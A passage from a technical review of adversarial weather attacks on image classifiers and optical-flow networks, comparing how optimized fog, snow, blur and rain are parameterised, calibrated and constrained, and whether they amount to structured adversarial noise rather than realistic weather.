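The optimizer can change pixels a lot at an edge. Suppose a pixel on the dark side has brightness 0.20 and seven of its neighbors on the other side have brightness 0.40. Giving the pixel and those seven neighbors equal weights of 1/8 satisfies all three rules and raises the pixel to 0.375, a change of 45 steps out of 255. The next pixel along the edge can keep all its weight on itself and stay at 0.20. Alternating these two choices makes a straight edge jagged. A camera could produce this only if one point on the object moved during the exposure while the point beside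 it stood still.

Guo and colleagues' per-pixel kernels fooled Inception-v3, the classifier they were computed for, on 89.2% of pictures. Plain Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 15 fooled it on 34.7%. Guo and colleagues describe the pictures blurred with per-pixel kernels as unnatural and similar to additive noise, and they then tie the kernels together within each object. They also say that their optimized kernels in general "may not exist in the real world".

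Kaufmann and colleagues include a simpler blur among their additional attacks. The renderer mixes one blurred copy of the photograph with the original, and the optimizer sets the mixing share at every pixel, so it has 50,176 numbers to adjust for a picture 224 pixels square. A smoothing filter keeps the shares of neighboring pixels similar, which makes teeth of the kind described above much harder to produce. The paper presents the effect as an approximation of motion blur, but Gaussian blur smears light equally in all directions, while motion smears it along a path. The result is probably closer to a soft-focus filter with uneven strength.

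### The attacks side by side

The counts are for a picture 224 pixels square, except for the lens masks, whose makers tested them on pictures 32 pixels square.

| Effect | What someone or something sets | Free numbers per picture | What limits them | Physical constraint dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real uniform daytime fog | Thickness and atmospheric light | 2 (4 with a tint) | The weather | None |
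| ImageNet-UA fog, 2020 | Offsets in the diamond-square grid | About 66,000 | The algorithm's shrinking offsets; ε sets the strength | Thicker veil over farther objects |
| ImageNet-UA fog, 2023 | The same offsets | About 66,000 | No offset above 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | Thicker veil over farther objects |
| Fog on satellite images, 2026 | Fog brightness per pixel and color | About 150,000 | Small search steps | Link between brightness and transmission; equal scattering of colors |
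| ImageNet-UA snow, 2020 | Brightness and direction of flakes | At least one per flake | ε sets the strength | Arrangement independent of the scene; width tied to distance |
| ImageNet-UA snow, 2023 | Brightness of each flake | One per flake | Root of summed squares at most 10, 15 or 25 | The same two |
| Lens masks, 2022 | Nothing | 0 | A fixed recipe | Irregular positions; color and transparency that depend on the scene |
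| Real straight camera shake | Length and direction of the smear | 2 | Speed and exposure time | None |
| ImageNet-UA blur, 2023 | Share of a blurred copy at each pixel | About 50,000 | No share above 0.1, 0.3 or 0.6 | Smear along a path |
| Per-pixel motion blur, 2020 | Weights around each pixel | About 700,000 | At most 15 weights, which sum to one | Shared motion within an object |

The more parameters an optimizer can set independently, the more closely it can fit the pattern to one model and one photograph. Having fewer free parameters does not always make the picture more realistic, though. The lens masks have none and are among the least realistic effects in the table, because their errors come from the fixed method that generates them.

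### What ε measures

In the 2023 version, ε limits the size of the latent variables. In the 2020 version, it doesn't limit them for fog and snow. Kang and colleagues state that the latent space of these attacks is "independent of ε", so ε must act elsewhere, presumably by setting how strongly the renderer lays the finished fog or snow over the photograph. The two ε scales are not comparable, with fog settings running from 128 to 8,192 in 2020 and from 0.3 to 0.7 in 2023.

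Neither scale can be converted to visibility, because that requires the object's distance, which the photograph doesn't record. Suppose the strongest fog that some ε allows leaves 22% of an object's light. If the object is 5 m away, the visibility is 10 m, which is too low for safe driving. If it is 50 m away, the same ε gives a visibility of 100 m. If it is 500 m away, the visibility is about 1 km, the upper limit for what meteorologists call fog.

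Simulated snow can't be converted to a precipitation rate, the depth of water that falls in an hour, because that requires the size, distance and fall speed of each flake, and the renderer records only brightness. The attack's limit also combines the number of flakes with their brightness, which are separate quantities in real weather. At medium strength, the 2023 snow limit is ε = 15 on the square root of the summed squares of brightness, so the squares may add up to 225. That allows 900 flakes of brightness 0.5 or 100 flakes of brightness 1.5, on the program's own scale. The total brightness is 450 in the first case and 150 in the second, a threefold difference under the same ε.

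The limit also changes with the size of the picture. Kaufmann and colleagues set medium snow to 15 for ImageNet photographs and to 4 for CIFAR-10's 32-pixel-wide pictures. This makes sense because the limit applies to a sum over flakes, and a small picture holds fewer of them. Real snowfall, however, does not depend on the camera's resolution.

The 2023 blur attack comes closest to having a limit with a plain meaning. If its variables are the mixing shares, an ε of 0.3 means that no pixel takes more than 30% of its value from the blurred copy, though ε is still not a speed or an exposure time.

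### How the strengths were chosen

Kang and colleagues needed to set comparable strengths for very different attacks, including fog, snow, compression artifacts and warping. They compared the attacks by how hard they were to resist, which they measured by training networks on attacked pictures (adversarial training). For each attack and each ε, they recorded the best accuracy such a network could reach against the attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

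The weakest setting allowed was the largest ε at which the trained network's accuracy stayed within 3 points of 87%, which is about what an ordinary network scores on clean pictures. The strongest was the smallest ε that either pushed the trained network's accuracy below 25% or produced pictures that confuse people. Values between these limits came from repeatedly doubling ε, and the six whose accuracies were closest to a reference series from norm-bounded pixel noise were kept.

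The six fog strengths are 128, 256, 512, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192. The trained network's accuracy falls from 85.8% at the weakest to 64.7% at the strongest. At the fourth strength, 2,048, accuracy is 68.4%, close to the 66.9% for pixel noise of 8 steps out of 255. Fog of strength 2,048 is therefore defined only as fog that is about as hard to learn to resist as that noise.

Accuracy against fog was still far above 25% at the strongest setting, so the criterion about confusing people almost certainly set the upper end. Kang and colleagues describe no viewing test for this criterion, so they may have relied on their own judgment. Either way, it tests whether the image keeps its label, not whether the fog is realistic.

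The accuracies also suggest that ε does not behave like a fog density. When ε grows fourfold, from 2,048 to 8,192, the trained network's accuracy falls by less than 4 points. Fog four times as dense would cut a transmission of 0.55 to 0.09, and such a small loss of accuracy would then be surprising.

Difficulty is a reasonable scale for the benchmark, which tests whether a defense carries over to attacks its designers did not expect. It also works for compression artifacts, which have no weather record. But Kang and colleagues also say that their fog "simulates worst-case weather conditions" and cite autonomous vehicles as motivation, and the calibration does not support that claim. The 2023 version replaced the six strengths with three, and Kaufmann and colleagues used the human ratings described earlier to check the middle one.

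A scale based on weather would start from visibilities, for example 1 km, 200 m and 50 m, and convert them to attenuation coefficients of 0.003, 0.015 and 0.06 per meter. Weather station records could supply the number of hours per year at each level. The renderer would need the distance to everything in the picture. ImageNet photographs don't include distances, so the benchmark would have to use pictures with measured depth, or estimate the depth and accept the errors.

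## Whether optimized weather is still weather or structured adversarial noise

A more basic objection to optimized weather than its missing physical quantities is that the search looks for a pattern that exploits one model's weaknesses, rather than for bad weather. The renderer only determines the shapes in which that pattern appears. On this view, a classifier fails in optimized snow for the same reason that it fails under pixel noise, and the snowflakes are incidental. Training it on more photographs of snow would do little to fix the failure, and a real snowstorm would be unlikely to cause it.

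### How a search fits weather to one model

For a small change in the latent variables, the loss changes by roughly

ΔL ≈ g₁·Δδ₁ + g₂·Δδ₂ + … + gₙ·Δδₙ

where gᵢ is the gradient for variable i and n is the number of variables. Suppose that every gᵢ has the same size g and that every variable may move up or down by the same small amount a. The search moves each variable in the direction that raises the loss, so all n terms are positive and the loss rises by n·a·g. If the directions are random, about half of the terms are negative and most of the sum cancels, typically leaving √n·a·g. The search is therefore √n times as powerful as a typical random draw.

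That factor is 1.4 for uniform daytime fog, which has two settings. It is about 257 for the ImageNet-UA fog, which has about 66,000 offsets, and 388 for the satellite fog of Zhuang and colleagues, which has 150,000 mask values. With so many values to adjust, a fog that is almost harmless at random settings can fool the same classifier nearly every time after a search that changes it very little.

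Drawing more random fogs doesn't raise the loss as much as the search does. With ten variables that can each go up or down, there are only 1,024 combinations, so a thousand random tries will probably come close to the best one. With 66,000 variables, the best of a thousand tries raises the loss about 3.2 times as much as a typical try, which is little more than 1% of the increase from the search.

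When an attack optimizes weather through a renderer, the gradient for each latent variable is the sum of the gradients of all the pixels it affects, each weighted by how strongly the variable changes that pixel. If a fog setting lightens a block of 16 by 16 pixels, the positive and negative pixel gradients inside the block mostly cancel, leaving the search only the remainder. Fog therefore keeps the coarse parts of an adversarial pattern, and snow keeps the parts that small bright spots can form.

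These factors are upper estimates because real gradients differ in size, smoothing ties neighboring variables together, and a network's loss doesn't keep rising linearly. Even so, the gap between optimized and random weather should be small with a handful of settings and very large with thousands.

The objection concerns what causes the failure and doesn't settle whether the picture is physically possible. If a classifier's failure in snow depends on one exact arrangement of flakes, other equally heavy snowfalls won't cause it.

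### Evidence for a fitted pattern

As reported earlier, Kaufmann and colleagues found that 1,000 random tries per picture did far less damage than a gradient search. This fits the prediction, and the random search had the larger computing budget. The gradient search takes at most 100 steps per picture on the eight effects, so even if each step takes as much computing as three random tries, the total is equivalent to only 300 tries. The comparison has no separate figure for snow, and 1,000 tries may do better on some effects than on others.

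Fog added to satellite images gives a more direct sign of fitting. Zhuang and colleagues tested a targeted version of their attack, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance. Averaged over eight classifiers, the attack produced the chosen label for 97.7% of images in one dataset and 99.9% in the other. Real fog removes information from an image, so it can hide a harbor, but it can't make a classifier output a label chosen in advance, such as "tennis court". Fog that does this must contain a pattern that pushes the classifier toward the chosen label.

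The errors in the untargeted version also differ between classifiers. ResNet-50 tended to label the foggy pictures as golf courses, while DenseNet201 tended to label them as rivers. All the models, however, mostly mistook chaparral (dry scrubland) for forest. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the two landscapes, and ordinary fog might well encourage the same error.

The faint but damaging snowflakes that Kang and colleagues observed support the same conclusion. Snow normally harms recognition by covering objects, so heavier snow should do more harm. If faint flakes do more, covering can't be the main cause. The observation is suggestive at best, because it rests on sample pictures, without measurements of flake brightness across the whole test set.

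The strongest evidence comes from networks adversarially trained on pixel noise but never on rendered snow. An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 0.1% of images correctly under Kaufmann and colleagues' optimized snow. This rises to 15.6% after training on noise that changes each color value by at most 8 out of 255, and to 15.4% after training on noise with a limited L2 norm. The newer ConvNeXt-base reaches 30.2% with noise training, while a larger ConvNeXt without it reaches 4.0%. The two ConvNeXt networks also differ in version and training data, so the ResNet-50 comparison is cleaner.

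Kaufmann and colleagues also compared ways of training ResNet-50 on all eight effects together. In the table, ImageNet-C is Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark of random corruptions. AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup alter or blend the training images without any attack.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Error score on ImageNet-C (lower is better) | Accuracy, random settings | Accuracy, optimized settings |
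|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1% | 3.5% |
| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2% | 3.0% |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9% | 4.8% |
| Pixel noise, summed squares limited | 89.0 | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| Pixel noise, largest change limited | 85.1 | 40.6% | 10.0% |

The two noise-trained networks do worst in both random columns and best in the optimized one. The effects therefore behave like ordinary corruptions with random settings and more like pixel noise after optimization. Kaufmann and colleagues draw the same conclusion, which they explain by arguing that optimization makes the test a measure of worst-case robustness. This pattern is what we would expect if the objection were right, although we can't tell from the table how much of it comes from snow.

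An accuracy above zero can also mean that the search got stuck. DINOv2, a large model trained without labels, scores 14.2% in optimized snow without noise training. It scored 15.3% under pixel noise of size 4/255, but 0.0% when the noise came from AutoAttack, a stronger set of searches. Its snow score may also be too high because the search got stuck. AutoAttack lowered the noise-trained ResNet-50's accuracy much less, from 38.9% to 33.8%.

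### Evidence that fog is not ordinary pixel noise

Kang and colleagues tested noise training against six attacks, using a score on which 100 means as accurate as networks trained against the attack itself. Training on noise with a limit on its summed squares raised the average score from 14.0 to 50.7, with substantial gains against every attack except fog. If optimized fog were only pixel noise, this training should have helped substantially against it too.

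The size of the changes may explain the exception. The limit that gave the best average was 2,400, or about 6 steps out of 255 per value for a picture with about 150,000 color values. A fog that shifts every value by 50 steps has a norm of about 19,400, eight times the limit, and resistance to small changes may not carry over to such large ones. The fog result therefore rules out the simplest form of the objection, that all weather attacks are small noise with a different look, but a large, smooth pattern can still be fitted to one network.

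More training data also made a classifier less vulnerable to optimized fog and snow, but barely changed its vulnerability to pixel noise. Kang and colleagues compared a large classifier, ResNeXt-101, with a version trained on about a billion images. The extra data raised its fog score from 14.1 to 26.2 and its snow score from 12.4 to 20.3, while its scores for the two main kinds of pixel noise hardly moved (2.5 to 3.0 and 5.5 to 5.7). The billion images presumably included real bad weather, but nobody tested whether that explains the improvement.

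AugMix is harder to interpret because it improved the fog score more in points but the noise score more in proportion. It raised ResNet-50's fog score from 15.8 to 28.6 and its score for the most common kind of pixel noise from 2.7 to 6.1.

Fog and snow may be different kinds of cases, since noise training clearly helps with snow. Video is another exception. *Distracting Downpour* (2023) reports that motion-estimation methods that are very vulnerable to norm-bounded attacks appear more robust to optimized weather.

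### A parallel from weather maps

*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera, 2026) compares two ways to find small changes to the atmosphere that would reduce forecast rain in a chosen region. One searches directly, and the other stays closer to realistic states. The data are atmospheric fields (grids of temperature, wind and other quantities at many altitudes), not photographs, so the results don't directly show how a camera image of fog behaves.

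Ueyama and colleagues tested two methods of altering a forecast state to reduce rain, using 219 extreme rain events from 2022. The forecaster was GenCast, a diffusion model that produces a forecast by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. One method, an existing attack called AOWF, added changes to the temperature and wind of a forecast state and adjusted them by gradient descent for 50 steps. The other, guided sampling, nudged the state while GenCast was generating it. Each nudge also followed a gradient toward less rain, but the later denoising steps pulled the state back toward atmospheres like those in GenCast's training data.

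| Measure | Direct optimization | Guided sampling, weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in target rain, according to GenCast | 95% | 31% to 85% |
| Cut in target rain when GraphCast, a different forecaster, gets the same changes | 48% | 15% to 56% |
| Match with the original pattern of extreme rain elsewhere (1 is a perfect match) | 0.47 to 0.58 | 0.96 to 0.99 |

Direct optimization often removed rain without increasing it nearby, while guided sampling moved some of it to neighboring regions, which is closer to how water in the atmosphere behaves. Heavy local rain forms mainly in the lower and middle layers of the atmosphere. Guided sampling concentrated its changes there, while direct optimization made its largest changes higher up. Ueyama and colleagues also compared GenCast's internal activations with those for recorded weather. The activations for directly optimized states diverged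 sharply in the later denoising steps, while those for guided states stayed closer.

Some of these measures favor guided sampling by construction. The activations come from the same model that guided the sampling, so they are a poor independent check. The guided changes were also smaller than the direct ones at every strength, and smaller changes look more realistic whatever their origin. Transfer to GraphCast is a better test, but the advantage there is modest. Guided sampling kept 48% of its effect at the weakest setting and 66% at the strongest, while direct optimization kept about half. Nobody has yet fed the altered states into a physics-based forecasting model, which Ueyama and colleagues leave to future work.

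The GenCast method and the fog and snow attacks on photographs both follow gradients, so optimization alone doesn't explain the difference between them. Apart from size, the main difference is that GenCast's denoising steps correct the state after every gradient update. In the photograph attacks, only the renderer and the numerical limit could make such corrections, and neither contains a model of how real fog or snow is arranged.

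### Tests that could decide the matter

For any particular attack, the question is whether the model's failure depends on the weather in general or on the exact pattern the search found. Four tests can help distinguish these cases.

| Test | Result if the weather causes the failure | Result if a fitted pattern causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Show the attacked picture to other models | Most of them fail as well | Few of them fail |
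| Move the camera slightly, or render the same kind of weather again | The model still fails | The model recovers |
| Compare the frequency spectrum of optimized and random weather | The spectra match | The optimized weather has a surplus at some scales |
| Search at random with the same computing budget | Nearly as many failures | Few failures |

Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer to other models, using 1,000 pictures and four classifiers. ViT-small and Swin-small are transformers, a newer type of network, and this Swin-small had been through noise training. The table gives accuracies, with a range for attacks made using each of the other three models.

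| Model tested | Random snow | Snow optimized on another model | Snow optimized on the same model | Pixel noise optimized on another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 74.8% | 29.2% to 38.1% | 3.1% | 64.0% to 67.9% |
| ViT-small | 78.6% | 44.2% to 55.5% | 0.8% | 66.9% to 74.7% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-tiny | 81.4% | 63.6% to 65.2% | 0.6% | 74.8% to 75.7% |
| Swin-small, noise-trained | 71.7% | 45.0% to 48.4% | 3.4% | 70.5% to 71.2% |

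Snow optimized on the model under attack lowers its score by 68 to 81 points more than random snow does. Snow optimized on a different model lowers it by 16 to 46 points more, so much of the damage is specific to one network, but a good part transfers. Optimized pixel noise transfers far less well, lowering the score by at most 11 points more than random noise does.

Zhuang and colleagues optimized fog in satellite images against three classifiers at once, then tested the images on five others. The fog fooled those five on 51.6% of images in one dataset and 83.7% in the other, far more than random fog does. This suggests the pattern doesn't work on only one model. The fog could still be unrealistic, because networks trained on the same images can share a weakness to a pattern that never occurs in air.

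Moving the camera slightly or redrawing the weather can help show whether an optimized pattern acts like weather or like structured noise. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels moves 6 cm sideways. A car 20 m away shifts by 3 pixels in the image and fog 10 m away shifts by 6, so the fog slides 3 pixels across the car. Real fog that hides the car will still hide it, but a pattern that depends on lining up with the car's edges may stop working. A tester without distance data could approximate this by sliding the optimized weather layer a few pixels over the photograph. For snow, the tester could keep the number and brightness of the flakes and move them to new random positions.

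Apparently nobody has published this test for optimized fog or snow. Zhuang and colleagues report that their fog withstands JPEG compression and filtering, but those operations alter the finished image without moving the fog.

*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) describes an attack that searches over written instructions for an image-editing program, such as a change of background, weather or surface color. A language model proposes the instructions, the editor carries them out, and the search keeps those that bring the classifier nearest to an error, with at most 100 queries per picture. The attack succeeded on 78% to 98% of pictures across eight classifiers. A sentence can't specify individual pixels, so this search has far less room to fit a pattern than one that sets every mask value.

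Song and colleagues then applied the successful instructions, unchanged, to 21,500 new photographs of the same kinds of objects. Depending on the models involved, classifiers mislabeled 31% to 58% of the edited pictures. Those figures seem to include photographs that the classifiers would have mislabeled anyway, and an ordinary ResNet-50 mislabels about a quarter of ImageNet. Without the guided search, the method averaged 27% to 31%, compared with 42% to 44% for the full version. The search thus found instructions that also work on new photographs, and it raised the error rate by perhaps 12 to 15 points. It is unclear how much of that increase comes from weather, because the instructions could combine weather with changes to backgrounds and colors.

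A frequency spectrum breaks a pattern down into waves of different lengths, with the shortest waves carrying the finest detail. If the optimized layer has more fine detail than the random layer it started from, the search has added something that the renderer's random weather doesn't contain. Kaufmann and colleagues don't report this comparison. Zhuang and colleagues say their fog works at middle and low frequencies, and their settings support this.

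The attack smooths the fog mask after each of its 20 steps with a Gaussian filter of 0.7 pixels. One pass keeps about 9% of a wave that repeats every 2 pixels, 55% at 4 pixels, 86% at 8 and 96% at 16. If all 20 steps push a wave in the same direction, the surviving total equals about 0.1 unsmoothed steps at 2 pixels, 1.2 at 4, 5.8 at 8 and 13.8 at 16. The attack therefore mostly produces patches several pixels across. In the collection with the finer known resolution, 8 to 16 pixels cover roughly 3 to 6 m of ground, and real fog could vary on that scale. Independent variation in red, green and blue is still a problem for plausibility at any scale.

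Even if an attack's spectrum matched that of real weather, the attack could still be structured adversarial noise. The spectrum measures how much detail there is at each scale but not where the light and dark patches lie, and the search fits their positions to the model.

Kaufmann and colleagues have run random search at equal budget for their eight effects together, and the result favors the objection. Running it separately for each weather effect, and repeating it with renderers that have fewer settings, would be more informative. The fixed lens masks of *fakeWeather* are the extreme case of such renderers, since they cannot be fitted to any particular model.

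Attacks with few settings don't need gradients. *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (2026) searches over physical settings for raindrops and lighting with CMA-ES, a method that draws a batch of settings, keeps the most damaging, and draws the next batch around them. Uniform fog doesn't even need CMA-ES. Combining 30 thicknesses with 30 levels of atmospheric light gives 900 renderings per photograph, which cover the range closely enough that a gradient search would add little.

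## How attacks are constrained to stay realistic, and what each constraint costs

Researchers keep optimized weather realistic either by building a limit into the renderer or by adding a penalty to the loss. The attack can't exceed the renderer's limit, but a large enough gain in the attack objective can outweigh the penalty. Either constraint may weaken the attack. One that barely weakens it probably rules out little that the search would have used.

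### Particles with a place in the scene

The most detailed renderer of this kind comes from work on optical flow, the task of estimating how far the content of each pixel moves between two video frames. In *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* (2022), Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn built an attack whose snowflakes have 3D positions. They extended it to rain, sparks and fog in *Distracting Downpour*.

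Each particle has a position p, a motion m between the frames, a shape, a color and a transparency. The optimizer can shift the particle by δ₁ in both frames and by a further δ₂ in the second, and it can change the color and transparency. The particle then appears on the screen at

frame 1: P(p + δ₁)

frame 2: P(T(p + δ₁) + m + δ₂)

where P projects a point in the scene onto the image and T accounts for the camera's own movement. With 3,000 flakes and at least eight free numbers per flake, the optimizer controls at least 24,000 values.

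Flakes must also disappear behind objects. The renderer multiplies each flake by a visibility V = 1/(1 + exp(k·(d − D))), where d is the distance to the flake and D is the distance to the surface at that pixel. With k = 250, a flake 0.02 units in front of a wall is 99% visible, and one 0.02 units behind it is less than 1% visible. During the search, k drops to 30 because a softer edge gives the optimizer a usable gradient. The renderer needs D at every pixel, so the experiments use Sintel, an animated film with known distances and camera positions.

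For rain, the renderer draws 20 copies of each drop along its path in space, each with a twentieth of the drop's opacity. This spreads the same light over a longer streak, as happens during a real camera exposure. The particles start at uniformly random points in the visible space and shrink with distance, so their widths should roughly follow the inverse-cube rule that the ImageNet-UA snow does not follow.

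These rules exclude flakes that jump between frames or hang in front of a wall they should be behind, but they don't ensure realistic speed or brightness. Snow and rain start from the same fall distance between frames, 0.2 units, although real raindrops fall much faster than flakes. The default snow also adds light to the background instead of blocking it. A white flake of 75% opacity over a wall of brightness 0.30 gives 0.30 + 0.75 = 1.05, which is brighter than full white. Flakes also can't look darker than the sky behind them, although real flakes often do. In a test with white particles, this additive method disturbed all six optical flow networks more than ordinary blocking did (5.49 pixels against 3.88 for the network RAFT).

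The fog consists of 60 large, soft puffs, each about 25% opaque. More puffs lie in front of a distant surface than a near one, so the fog thickens with distance, as real fog does. But the renderer adds up the opacities of overlapping puffs, so four of them block all the light. Four real puffs would let through 0.75⁴, or 32%, of it.

### How far the particles may move

The attack minimizes

distance to target + (1000/n)·Σ ‖δ₁‖²/d + (1000/n)·Σ ‖δ₂‖²/d

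where n is the number of particles and each sum runs over all of them. The target is a flow of zero, meaning that nothing in the scene moves. The penalty compares each flake with its own random starting place, so a random snowfall costs nothing however heavy it is.

Dividing by d is meant to allow similar on-screen shifts at all distances, but this works only partly. A flake ten times as far away must move ten times as far in space to shift by the same number of pixels, and its penalty is still ten times as large after the division.

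The length of the search seems to limit how far the flakes move more than the penalty does. The optimizer, Adam, changes a value by at most roughly its step size in each step, so 750 steps of 0.00001 add up to at most about 0.0075 units, less than 4% of the distance a flake falls between frames. Even if every flake were one unit away and moved the full 0.0075 units in all three directions, each penalty term would be only 0.17 pixels, while the search gains several pixels.

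The score is the average endpoint error, here the mean distance in pixels between the flow a network predicts for the clean frames and for the snowy ones. With 3,000 gray particles on 115 frame pairs, the network GMA scores 3.77 when the particles are random and 9.50 after optimization. RAFT goes from 3.80 to 8.32. Optimizing positions alone already brings GMA to 9.42, so color and transparency add almost nothing in the joint search, where they, like the positions, can barely change. In a separate run with a step size a hundred times larger, optimizing only color and transparency brought GMA to 8.99. A joint search that allowed changes that large in all three might increase the error considerably more.

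Even the random score includes some change that isn't error. *Distracting Downpour* measures change from the clean prediction because the true flow is ambiguous where a flake is half transparent, so a network that tracked every flake perfectly would still score above zero.

### What remains of the attack

For snow, random and optimized scores are also available for the whole Sintel training set. The last column shows the strongest pixel-noise attack on optical flow at the time, under a tight numerical limit.

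| Network | Random snow | Optimized snow | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 11.77 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.29 | 16.28 | 13.82 |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 7.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 12.96 |
| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 12.83 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 14.68 |

RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer are the most accurate networks on clean video. Pixel noise disturbs them more than it disturbs any other network except FlowNetCRobust, but all three do better than the others in random snow. Schmalfuss and her coauthors explain that accurate networks detect the motion of single flakes, while the others smear it over the surrounding area. This also explains the ranking in random snow, which already shows most of the ranking seen in optimized snow. The search adds between 3.2 and 6.0 pixels for every network.

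The snow attack is more effective than pixel noise on three networks and less effective on three others. This comparison is a poor measure of how much the geometric rules weaken the attack, because opaque flakes change pixels far more than the noise limit allows.

The harm that optimization adds to fog is unknown, because *Distracting Downpour* scores random and optimized fog on different sets of frames. Random fog gives RAFT a score of 3.59 and GMA 3.66 on the whole training set, where a higher score means more harm. Optimized fog gives 0.92 and 0.97, but only on 115 pairs, the first five from each scene, and the paper has no random-fog score for those pairs. The choice of frames matters a lot, since the same optimized snow gives FlowNet2 a score of 21.37 on the 115 pairs and 16.83 on the full set. The search also aims at a prediction of no motion, so it could even lower the score on frames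 where little moves.

Geometric constraints don't stop the optimization from fitting a snow pattern to one network. Schmalfuss and colleagues tested snow optimized for one network on two others, measuring the distance to the zero-flow target, where a lower distance means a stronger attack. FlowNet2 scores 21.93 in random snow, 3.19 in snow optimized for it, and 14.21 to 16.54 in snow optimized for another network. For GMA the figures are 12.25, 4.42 and 10.33 to 10.67. Snow optimized for the other networks doesn't harm SpyNet. Most of the attack's strength comes from the joint arrangement of the 3,000 flakes, even though each flake meets the constraints.

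Training on ordinary snow still helps. A RAFT network trained with random snow on half of its Sintel frames scored 0.91 in random snow and 3.76 in optimized snow, compared with 4.19 and 9.93 after standard training. Its score in optimized rain improved less, from 8.02 to 5.96, and its score in optimized fog did not improve. Accuracy on clean video rose slightly. Training with snow on every frame improved resistance to snow a little more, but raised the error on Sintel's harder test version from 3.167 to 3.384.

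The 115 pairs used for the optimized scores come from the film that the network trained on, so 3.76 may make the network look better than it is. Even so, optimized snow apparently stays close enough to random snow that training on random snow helps against it. Random pixel noise in training doesn't usually protect a network against optimized pixel noise. FlowFormer, for example, trains with random noise and has the worst noise score in the table.

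Schmalfuss and her coauthors also graded the realism of weather attacks from zero to three. They gave the *fakeWeather* masks zero, the 2019 fog and snow of Kang and colleagues two, and their own attack three. They state no criteria and used no panel of viewers, and they based their remark that optimized snow looks just like random snow on their own inspection. A rain attack that ignores distance also got three, so the grades reflect how a still picture looks rather than whether it obeys geometry.

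### Fog tied to distance

Of the eight earlier attacks in that comparison, only AdvHaze (2021), a haze attack on image classifiers, uses the distance to the scene. It also got three. None of the eight keeps the weather consistent from frame to frame.

How tightly distance constrains the fog depends on how freely the attenuation coefficient β can vary. A single β for the whole picture ties the fog to distance, but if the optimizer can choose β separately for every pixel, distance does not constrain the fog at all. For example, a railing 5 m away and a wall 10 m away both get a transmission of 0.5 if β is 0.139 per metre on the bars and 0.069 per metre between them. An attack can therefore use a correct formula with measured distances and still produce fog whose density follows the bars. Preventing this requires a second constraint on how quickly β may change across the picture, and that limit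 should be based on real turbulence.

Ozdag and colleagues control their street fog with only two numbers, which is about as strict as a fog constraint gets. They tried several settings on each photograph, without a gradient search, and of those that caused a failure, they kept the one closest to the clean picture.

Of the 62 listed failures, 42 occurred with atmospheric light at 1.0 (pure white), 14 at 0.8 and six at 0.6. Dimmer fog generally leaves the picture closer to the original, so the selection rule would usually have kept a dimmer failure if there had been one. Most of these photographs therefore seem to have caused a failure only in the brightest fog available. Fog can look that white in an overexposed picture, but a camera with good exposure control would usually render it as light gray.

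### Rain with six settings

*A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (January 2026) restricts the search to a few named quantities. Its targets are versions of CLIP, a model that labels a picture by comparing it with short texts and choosing the best match. The attack runs in two stages:

1. It mixes a fixed rain layer into the photograph, (1 − w)·photograph + w·rain, and searches for the weight w between 0.02 and 0.7 that brings the correct label closest to losing.
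2. It keeps w and uses CMA-ES to search over six raindrop variables (brightness, density, length, width, direction and blur) and a set of light sources. Each light is a soft round spot with its own position, strength and radius.

None of the six raindrop variables sets where a streak falls, so the search can't directly line up rain with an object, which is the main benefit of using so few variables. But the search can set all six independently, while drop size and shutter speed tie them together in real rain. A renderer that took rain rate, exposure time and wind as inputs would derive most of the six from those three.

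The mixing weight w is a bigger problem. At its limit of 0.7, only 30% of the photograph remains, whatever the distance. By Tremblay and colleagues' formula for the veil of distant drops, a transmission of 0.3 at 100 m requires about 230 mm of rain per hour, a violent tropical burst. At 10 m it requires about 7,000 mm per hour. Typical weights are lower, and a penalty on w discourages extremes.

The 300 test photographs also include many scenes where it would not normally rain, since their 30 categories include bed, toilet, pizza and vase. Rain over a bed fails every sense of "plausible" except possibly the first, because the bed could be in a house without a roof.

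The renderer adds lights by multiplying each pixel by a gain G = 0.5·L + 0.5, where L is the sum of the light spots. Outside the spots L is zero, so the image drops to half its brightness. The search can therefore leave an object dim and brighten something next to it. Clouds do dim a rainy scene, and headlights do light small areas, but the renderer's spots ignore distance. A spot brightens a person in the foreground and a hill behind them by the same factor, which a single lamp can't do.

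The attack cuts accuracy on OpenCLIP, one of the four versions, from 97% to 35%. To see how much of the drop in accuracy comes from rain, the researchers switched off each component in turn. Their table appears to list accuracy drops in percentage points, since its figures for the full attack match the drops in the main results.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Drop, full attack | Drop without the lights | Drop without the multi-scale raindrops |
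|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 97% | 62 | 36 | 12 |
| Meta-CLIP | 98% | 56 | 45 | 17 |
| EVA-CLIP | 98% | 40 | 31 | 13 |
| OpenAI CLIP | 93% | 39 | 27 | 20 |

Rain accounts for most of the damage, but the headline figure also includes the effect of the lights. Removing them reduces the damage by a fifth to two-fifths. On OpenCLIP, the headline case, rain without lights would leave accuracy at about 61% instead of 35%. An older attack that changes only the lighting does slightly more damage to OpenAI CLIP than the rain attack, 42 points against 39.

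The study doesn't compare its optimized rain with random rain, so it's unclear how much the search contributed. With six raindrop variables, the search has little to exploit, and increasing the batch of candidates beyond 15 brought little further improvement. Heavy rain at random settings might do nearly as much harm, in which case the result would be more relevant to real rain than the word "adversarial" suggests. Adding a row for random rain to the table would test this.

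The attacked pictures also mislead larger models that describe pictures or answer questions about them. LLaVA-1.5's question-answering accuracy falls from 68% to 38%, but this isn't an independent test because LLaVA-1.5 uses OpenAI CLIP's image encoder.

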